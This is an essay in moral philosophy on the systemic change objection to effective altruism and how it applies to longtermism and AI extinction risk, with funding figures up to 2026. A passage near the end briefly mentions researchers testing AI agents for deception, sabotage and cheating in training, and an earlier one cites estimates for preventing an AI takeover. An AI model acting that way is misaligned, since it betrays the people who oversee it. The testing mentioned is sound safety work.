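The systemic change objection involves larger sums. Gabriel cites estimates that trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries around $100 billion a year, and that illicit financial flows cost them another $25 billion. A campaign for reform might therefore be the best thing to fund even if it would probably fail. A campaign with a one in 10,000 chance of ending the losses from protectionism would be worth $10 million for every year the reform lasted, but with a one in ten million chance it would be worth only $10,000 a year. RCTs can't measure such chances, and much of the disagreement about reform comes from different guesses about them.

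Gabriel gives two reasons why effective altruists might be bad at this kind of work. The first is that they talk about charity, which suggests a generous giver and a grateful receiver, and hides the fact that rich people often benefit from the rules that keep others poor. This language also makes help sound optional. Gabriel thinks effective altruists could fix this by changing how they talk, since most of them regard helping as a duty.

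His other reason is cause-neutrality. The people who campaigned against slavery and for civil rights began as small groups committed to one moral aim. Their constancy helped them in four ways:

- they built up specialist knowledge and improved their message;
- they won supporters who admired their integrity;
- they carried on when the odds turned against them;
- they kept applying pressure, and so noticed opportunities that others would have missed.

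Effective altruists may give up on a campaign just before it succeeds because they change course when the evidence changes. Gabriel suggests that people who want systemic change might do better to start with the goal of fair global institutions and work backwards to what they should do now.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks because Gabriel picks movements that won. People have campaigned just as persistently since the 1880s for Esperanto as a common world language, without success. To learn whether persistence helps, we would have to compare persistent campaigns that succeeded with those that failed. Effective altruists can also stick with a cause after choosing it neutrally. A funder could promise a trade campaign ten years of support because campaigns need that long. Gabriel comes close to this view when he recommends a division of labour in which effective altruists form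 alliances with committed partisan organisations.

### Does reform conflict with effective altruism?

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) argues that no plausible version of the objection conflicts with the movement's core commitments. If critics mean that reform would do more good than bed nets, they disagree with effective altruists only about the evidence, and effective altruists should devote most of their time and money to reform if the critics are right. If critics instead mean that people should work for reform even when the evidence suggests that it will do less good, their view does conflict with effective altruism, but Berkey thinks it is implausible because it gives too little weight to people we could almost certainly help.

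Berkey adds that global reforms take a long time, so many of the people they help will not be those whom nets and medicine would help now. Critics can defend reform for the sake of future people, but not by claiming that respect for today's poor requires it.

This defends the movement's principles well but does little to answer Gabriel. He agrees that an interest in expected value should lead effective altruists to take reform seriously, and complains that in practice it often does not.

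Dietz (2018), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, tries to find a conflict at the level of principle after all. On this view, effective altruists think only about what each person should do and neglect what people ought to do together. In 2019 Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, set out the problem as a game and then offered a different version of it. Alice and Bob must each choose between a reform campaign and a charity, and the numbers show how much good they do in total:

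| | Both choose reform | One chooses each | Both choose charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz's version | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Broi's version | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

In Dietz's version, if Bob gives to charity, Alice does best by giving to charity too, because the total good would fall from 1 to 0 if she alone switched to reform. The same is true of Bob. Each does the most good possible given what the other does, yet together they produce 1 when they could have produced 2 by both choosing reform. Dietz concludes that effective altruists also need to recognise obligations that belong to the group.

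Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that the earlier critics did not mean this, because they objected to what effective altruists tell individuals to do. Berkey also denies that the movement needs a theory of group obligations, because its members can be ready to pool their money with anyone who shares their aim, whatever they believe about such obligations.

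Broi replies that if Alice does not expect Bob to cooperate, a belief in group obligations gives her no reason to choose reform. If she does expect him to, her wish to do the most good is reason enough to choose it. Broi adds that real donors, unlike the players in the game, can talk to each other. Larry Temkin has also argued that people who each do the most good they can might do worse together, though Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, find the argument more controversial than it first appears.

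### Low-hanging fruit

Broi thinks the real problem is an assumption about returns. Effective altruists usually expect each extra dollar spent on a problem to do less good than the one before, so they fund the most cost-effective opportunities first and then move on to the next. But some reforms may achieve nothing until a campaign reaches a critical size, and then achieve a great deal. In Broi's version of the game, one donor to charity produces 0.6 and two produce 1, so the second adds less than the first, while reform produces nothing unless both donors join. People who always look for the best use of the next dollar may never consider what everyone's money could achieve together.

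Charities might even make reform harder. If a charity opens a good clinic, the poor people most likely to lobby the government for one may take their complaints to the charity instead.

Broi admits that clear examples are hard to find, and uncertainty weakens the argument. If a campaign needs exactly $50 million to succeed and everybody knows it, the first $49 million is useless by itself, so donors must coordinate. But if they know only that the necessary sum is between nothing and $100 million, with every amount equally likely, each million raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and a small donor can sensibly contribute without waiting for anyone. Real campaigns are probably more like the second case. Still, Broi shows how effective altruists could fail by their own standard, which Dietz's version of the argument did not clearly do.

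Syme, also in 2019, doubts that charity is worth doing at all for someone who wants only to help others. Resisting and rebuilding harmful economic practices might do as much good, and might be incompatible with earning and giving away large sums. To judge this, effective altruists would have to interpret how a society works and predict how collective action will develop. Experiments can't settle these questions. Effective altruists would also have to give up being apolitical. A commenter on *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* suggested calling this the socialist critique, because others, such as the economist Lant Pritchett, make a similar objection from what the commenter considered a neoliberal position.

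Socialists and neoliberals may agree that reform matters more than bed nets, but each side thinks some of the other's reforms would make poor people poorer. A donor who backs the wrong campaign may therefore do harm, while the main risk of buying too many nets is wasting money.

### The missing middle

Gabriel and McElwee (2019), in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, offer the most precise account of what the movement neglects. They sort projects by how much good a success would do and how confident we can be of success. Bed nets and similar aid are low-value and high-confidence because each grant almost certainly does a modest amount of good. Work to prevent human extinction is high-value and low-confidence. Medium-value, medium-confidence projects, such as campaigns to reform the rules that keep people poor, fall between the two. Gabriel and McElwee think it quite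 likely that some of these are better bets than the anti-poverty aid that effective altruists usually recommend.

Some invented numbers show how this could be true:

| Project | Good done if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Poverty reform | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Preventing extinction | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Gabriel and McElwee conclude that a simple bias towards certainty cannot explain why effective altruists neglect reform. A donor who insisted on confidence would choose the nets, but many effective altruists also support work to prevent extinction, where confidence is lowest. Gabriel and McElwee suggest that effective altruists prefer to stay politically neutral, which is understandable because taking sides would put off some supporters, but is a mistake if it leads them to pass over better projects.

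The argument against a simple bias is convincing for the movement as a whole, but its members differ. Those who want confidence may give to bed nets, while those who accept long odds may follow expected value to reducing extinction risk. That would leave nobody to fund the causes in between, even if political neutrality didn't matter to anyone. A concern for political neutrality also doesn't fit well with the record of the movement's largest funder. Open Philanthropy paid for criminal justice reform and looked into labour mobility and macroeconomic policy, none of which is politically neutral.

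### Policy work in 2025 and 2026

GiveWell no longer confines itself to the kind of short list that Gabriel criticised. In the year to January 2026, it approved $418 million through 131 grants to 69 organisations (GiveWell 2026). The numbers of grants and organisations both more than doubled from the year before. According to GiveWell's metrics report for 2025, 29 per cent of funding went to its top charities.

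Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants that year to help people and farm animals. It opens with sickle cell tests, research on tuberculosis and malaria, and a successful advocacy campaign for chickens in Europe. These highlights don't show how the funder divided its money, and it does make policy grants. Coefficient Giving says it has to use judgement to estimate how often such grants succeed, and that GiveWell might be more sceptical of its estimates.

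That difference supports part of Gabriel's complaint about evidence, but GiveWell is becoming less cautious. Its team for new areas plans to accept more risk and uncertainty in 2026 so as not to miss very cost-effective programmes. But none of GiveWell's eleven research teams focuses on trade, tax or illicit finance. GiveWell comes closest to institutional change in its work on strengthening health systems and its plan to persuade development banks to add water treatment to the large piped-water projects they already finance. The water plan is a medium-confidence project that could reach very many people without anyone having to win a political argument about trade or tax. This roughly fits Gabriel and McElwee's explanation.

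## Bed nets or extinction risk: the objections applied to longtermism and AI

Gabriel barely mentions work to prevent human extinction in the 2017 article. He lists existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, among the causes for which effective altruists have set up organisations. In note 53, he adds that some effective altruists had begun to study unlikely events with catastrophic effects because they cared about expected value. He does not ask whether his objections apply to this work.

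The question has become more important because many leading effective altruists now defend longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Ord's 2020 book and MacAskill's 2022 book on the subject both treat AI as a greater threat to humanity's survival than climate change. Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) reports that groups linked to effective altruism were directing more than $400 million a year, with tens of billions pledged, though these sums cover every cause, not only AI.

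Gabriel himself returned to extinction risk when he and McElwee classed it as high-value and low-confidence. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, and Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, reach similar objections starting from debates about aggregation and moral status, and neither cites Gabriel's article.

### What each person can claim

Gabriel says that rights resist simple aggregation. Contractualists build a moral theory on a similar idea. They hold that an act is wrong when we cannot justify it to each affected person individually. People cannot combine their small complaints into a large one.

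Rethink Priorities used this theory to defend bed nets in a post called *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation). The argument begins with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is getting painful electric shocks from television equipment during the World Cup final. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. No single viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones, however many millions are watching, so we ought to free him.

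Rethink Priorities then extends this reasoning from harms to risks. Suppose Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. We can remove Amy's risk or the others' risk, but not both. Helping the others prevents two deaths in expectation, while helping Amy prevents half a death. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, so a contractualist would probably help her.

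This step assumes *ex ante* contractualism, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act would improve that person's prospects, judged before the outcome is known. Rethink Priorities prefers this version partly because it permits mass vaccination. A vaccine may be almost certain to harm a few people, but it can still improve the prospects of each person who takes it.

The last step depends on facts about the two kinds of donation. Bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by far more than a donation against extinction reduces anyone's. Future people have even weaker claims, since any particular one of them is very unlikely ever to exist. Some invented figures show how the comparison works:

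| Project | People helped | Cut in each person's risk of death | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation for bed nets | 500 children | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Donation against extinction | 8 billion people | 0.0000000001 | 0.8 |
| Public programme against extinction | 8 billion people | 0.01 | 80 million |

The donation to reduce extinction risk saves more lives in expectation, but each child's claim to a net is ten million times as strong as anyone's claim to that donation. Each person's claim to the public programme, however, is ten times as strong as a child's claim to a net.

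This creates a problem for contractualists. If 100 million people each made the donation to prevent extinction and the effects added up, they would achieve as much as the public programme. Yet a donor who considers only their own gift should buy nets as long as some children lack them. Contractualists may therefore have to tell private donors to buy nets and governments to prevent extinction, even if private and public efforts to prevent extinction differ only in size.

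The case for helping Amy is also less convincing as a general policy. Suppose 201 people know that one of them will be in Amy's position, but not which one. If they agree to help that person, each has about a 1 per cent chance of dying. If they agree to help the other 200, each has about a 0.25 per cent chance, so all of them have reason to prefer the second policy. A contractualist can reply that the real Amy knows who she is and can still object. But it is odd for a theory about justifying ourselves to each person to rule out a policy that everyone would have chosen.

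Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI beats bed nets, even for contractualists, if AI is likely enough to kill people now alive and donors can reduce the danger enough. It doubts that most people's estimates are high enough. But it also notes that people commonly assume efforts to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000. If an effort cut every living person's risk of death by that much, each person's claim would be a tenth as strong as a child's claim in the example. Contractualists who accept limited aggregation might well decide that 8 billion such claims outweigh those of 500 children.

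### Ten patients or AI safety research

Curran argues that longtermists cannot escape the problem by changing the way they assess risk. In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that would halve a country's one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would reduce each person's risk by only one in two million.

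From the *ex ante* perspective, the patients clearly have the stronger claims. From the *ex post* perspective, Arthur considers the people who would end up harmed, whoever they turn out to be. If each of the 100 million people faced a separate risk, he could tell the patients that treating them would leave about 50 other people to die. But AI would kill either everyone in the country or no one. Arthur can be almost certain that his donation to research will save nobody, so Curran discounts each person's complaint to reflect the tiny chance that the donation makes a difference.

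Curran thinks that 100 million tiny complaints could not add up to more than the patients' complaints, and tests this with an example. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. He would be wrong to stay where he is. Curran argues that if Harry may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, then such risks, however many people face them, should not count against a much larger risk of death to someone else.

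One could instead compare the deaths themselves, add them up and only then discount for probability. Curran replies that this would make us far too cautious. A new flight path might shorten many journeys but create a tiny chance that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of an island. If we compared the inhabitant's death with the passengers' convenience before considering how unlikely that death was, we could never approve the route.

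Curran's argument applies to much more than longtermism. Arthur's 100 million people are alive now, and the argument would apply equally if the threat to them were an earthquake or an AI catastrophe. A government that followed it might have to neglect protection against rare disasters whenever it could save a few identifiable patients instead. Curran accepts that some readers will take this as a reason to allow more aggregation, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can satisfy all our intuitions here.

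Wilkinson (2023) argues in *How to neglect the long term* that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts, leads to serious theoretical problems. Rethink Priorities avoids some of these problems because its conclusion depends on the size of the risk.

### Priority and date of birth

In Ultra-poverty, donors repeatedly pass over the widows because others are cheaper to help. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, describes a similar pattern across time and calls the result "systemic neglect" of present people in need. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose argument for strong longtermism supplies the figures, estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. By their estimate, the same sum would add about 300,000 future lives if spent on deflecting asteroids, 200 million if spent on preparing for pandemics, and a trillion if spent on preventing an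 AI takeover.

These figures weaken the objection from priority. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, money spent on reducing the risk of an AI takeover does 40 trillion times as much good as money spent on bed nets. A donor could give the life of a malaria victim a thousand times the weight of a future life, and work on AI would still be 40 billion times better. The extra weight that could settle the Ultra-poverty case makes no practical difference here. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly suggest that plausible forms of egalitarianism allow very large gains in welfare to outweigh equality. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to limit aggregation or dispute the estimates.

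There are good reasons to dispute them. The trillion lives depend on people surviving for a very long time after we avert the present danger. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 per cent a year, humanity could expect to last only about another hundred years. Longtermists who think the risk is high now therefore usually have to argue that it will later fall to a very low level. A high risk in the near future strengthens the case for protecting people now alive whether or not the danger later passes.

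Longtermists might reply to Hupfer that funding something else harms no one. Hupfer compares longtermism to a law that does not mention a minority but gradually moves resources away from it, and argues that the minority is seriously harmed even though no single decision was harmful. If longtermists then adopt an absolute ban on causing serious harm, they must give up longtermism. If they let very high stakes override the ban, trillions of future lives will always override it.

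The comparison fits governments better than private donors, because a government that withdraws a health service people rely on has harmed them, while a donor who never paid for bed nets has taken nothing away. The same is true of the donor in Sweatshop who turns down the campaign.

The egalitarians Gabriel describes think it unfair for place of birth to determine how well someone's life goes. Longtermists can say the same about date of birth. In MacAskill's example, a hiker who drops a piece of glass and leaves it behind harms whoever steps on it, even someone who was not yet born when it was dropped.

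Floris agrees that people in the distant future already have rights against us, but thinks their rights are weaker than those of people alive today. Future people are now only "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Floris argues that being an expected person matters only because being an actual person matters, and so gives someone a lower moral status. In the same way, an opportunity to provide education is less valuable than providing it. Floris therefore thinks people alive now should come first when equally important interests conflict.

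That conclusion rules out strong longtermism but not a more moderate version. Floris thinks that people today would wrong future people if they chose trivial benefits for themselves over preventing severe climate change. But if the money would otherwise feed people who are chronically short of food now, and the interests on both sides are equally weighty, Floris thinks feeding those people should come first.

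But expected persons will be actual persons when the harm reaches them. Suppose a faulty bridge will collapse in ten years and kill either a child who is now one or a child who will almost certainly be born next year. Both will be children when it collapses, with the same interest in staying alive. Floris writes about the distant future, but his reasoning seems to favour the one-year-old here too, which is hard to accept. We can give less weight to people who may never exist without giving them a lower status.

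So date of birth seems as arbitrary as place of birth when we decide whether to harm people who will exist. Extinction is different because a child in Malawi exists whether or not a donor helps, but if humanity dies out, there will be no future people to complain that we treated them unfairly. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge this difficulty. We may have other reasons to want humanity to continue, but they are hard to describe as duties to people who would otherwise never live.

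### Justice through institutions

Schmidt and Barrett suggest that longtermism conflicts less with justice when we apply it to institutions. Their view, institutional longtermism, holds that we should often give significant weight to long-term effects when we judge laws and other institutions. Institutions can overcome collective action problems and are more likely than individuals to make a difference. We also expect a legislator to be more impartial than a private citizen, who may reasonably put family first.

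They offer several reasons why just institutions may also be good for the future. Pandemics tend to hurt disadvantaged people most, so preparing for them protects the poor as well as future generations. More equal societies may be better at providing public goods and at stopping a small elite from capturing the state. People who benefit from unjust power often block reforms, so an injustice we leave alone now may last a very long time.

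These are mostly possibilities, as Schmidt and Barrett recognise, and they do not help with every choice. A government may have to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on malaria or AI safety, and it cannot make that choice on the grounds that both causes benefit from good institutions.

Applying justice over long periods also raises puzzles. If inequality is bad in itself, is it bad that Inca peasants in the thirteenth century were worse off than people today? And if we have a duty to prevent as much injustice as possible, extinction would fulfil it, because there would be no one left to treat unjustly. Schmidt and Barrett expect many readers to find this conclusion absurd.

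### Attention and power

Crary thinks better weights or institutions cannot repair longtermism. In Crary's view, effective altruists cannot properly understand injustices that have a particular history because they try to compare everyone's well-being from a detached point of view, and longtermists make matters worse by drawing attention away from people who are suffering now. Crary's main example is climate change, which is already killing people and driving them from their homes. Ord and MacAskill treat it as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to cause extinction.

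Crary reports that Singer also criticises longtermism. Singer argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future, and is worth doing even if it does not. Crary rejects this more modest programme too, because it keeps the methods of effective altruism.

Crary also makes a narrower criticism that longtermists should accept by their own standards. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability, than directly. Longtermists should count this indirect risk along with any direct risk. If climate change raised the chance of a disastrous war by one percentage point, and one such war in a hundred would end humanity, it would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction. Longtermists might still put AI first, but they would need to show that further work on AI would reduce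 the total risk by more than environmental work would.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in *Wired* in 2022 that effective altruists had helped to drive the race to build powerful AI in the name of making it safe. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies that includes longtermism, and linked these ideologies to the eugenics movement. They called for systems with a limited purpose that engineers can test properly. If Gebru is right about the race, some money meant to reduce the risk from AI has increased it, which would be a serious failure even for someone who cares only about expected value. The history of the ideas is weaker evidence against present work on AI safety, because a safety measure can be useful wherever its supporters' ideas came from.

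The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read warnings about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that worrying about one crowds out worrying about the other. But the experiments measured only public concern, so they cannot show how funders or governments divide money and legislators' time, which are more limited.

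Gabriel's worry about unaccountable foundations becomes more serious when they fund work on extinction, because nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species the way villagers can refuse a bed net. Crary points out that wealthy technology donors support longtermist projects, and that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, had been one of the movement's biggest funders. FTX's charitable fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Donors who make their money from technology may be reluctant to support reforms that threaten their own businesses.

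Many people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe are campaigning for laws to control AI companies. Such laws would be a systemic change and could put private decisions under public control. Gabriel's complaint that effective altruists ignore politics is therefore much weaker in this field. Lechterman's worry about rich donors paying for political campaigns still applies.

Schmidt and Barrett find longtermism's conflict with political legitimacy especially stark, because most citizens have not voted for its priorities. Future people arguably deserve representation too, but they cannot correct anyone who claims to speak for them. Suspending ordinary democratic rules because the stakes are so high is also unsafe, since a permanent state of emergency could help an authoritarian government entrench itself, which is one of the outcomes longtermists want to prevent.

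### Acting without trials

Gabriel thought effective altruists relied too much on randomised trials in global health. Critics can make almost the opposite complaint about efforts to prevent extinction, because randomised trials can't test whether AI safety research lowers the risk. Donors have to rely on theory, forecasts and partial evidence, and Rethink Priorities notes massive disagreement about the chance that AI will cause extinction in the next few decades.

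Gabriel cannot object to this merely because there are no trials, since he wanted effective altruists to take political campaigns seriously without them. But he can argue that a funder who accepts an informed guess about AI should also accept one about trade reform, and should be equally willing to abandon either project if the evidence counts against it.

The evidence about AI has improved since 2017, when people worried about extinction had to argue mainly from theory about systems that did not yet exist. By late 2026, AI agents can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and researchers can test them directly for deception, sabotage and attempts to cheat in training. These tests can show that a model behaves dangerously in a particular setting and whether a safeguard stops it, but they cannot measure the probability of extinction, so donors still need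 judgement to estimate lives saved from the results.

Schmidt and Barrett cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that most longtermist projects for reducing extinction risk are competitive by the cost-benefit standards of rich countries, even if we count only people now alive. This would at least partly answer Hupfer's charge of neglect, because present people would benefit.

It is a good argument for government spending but a weaker one for moving donations away from bed nets. Rich governments will often pay millions of dollars to prevent one death, while Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bed nets is equivalent to $4,000 a life. Suppose a $1 billion programme on AI safety cuts the risk of death for 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000. It saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Most rich governments should fund it, but a donor could save about three times as many people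 with bed nets. If the programme cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, the cost falls to $1,250 a life, and the programme saves more lives per dollar than bed nets. The choice can therefore depend on a tenfold difference in an estimate that nobody can test directly.

### Gabriel's later work on AI

Gabriel later joined the AI company DeepMind. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) takes up the related question of which values AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. He argues that we need to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the one true moral theory. He considers three ways to find them: looking for principles that different moral traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining people's views through voting or a similar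 procedure.

This continues the pluralism of the 2017 article, which quoted John Rawls on the lasting disagreement between reasonable people in a free society. But the solution has changed. Fitting advice to each donor's values works when donors choose separately, but not when people with different values have to live with the same result, as they do with a powerful AI system that affects everyone or the level of extinction risk that a society accepts.
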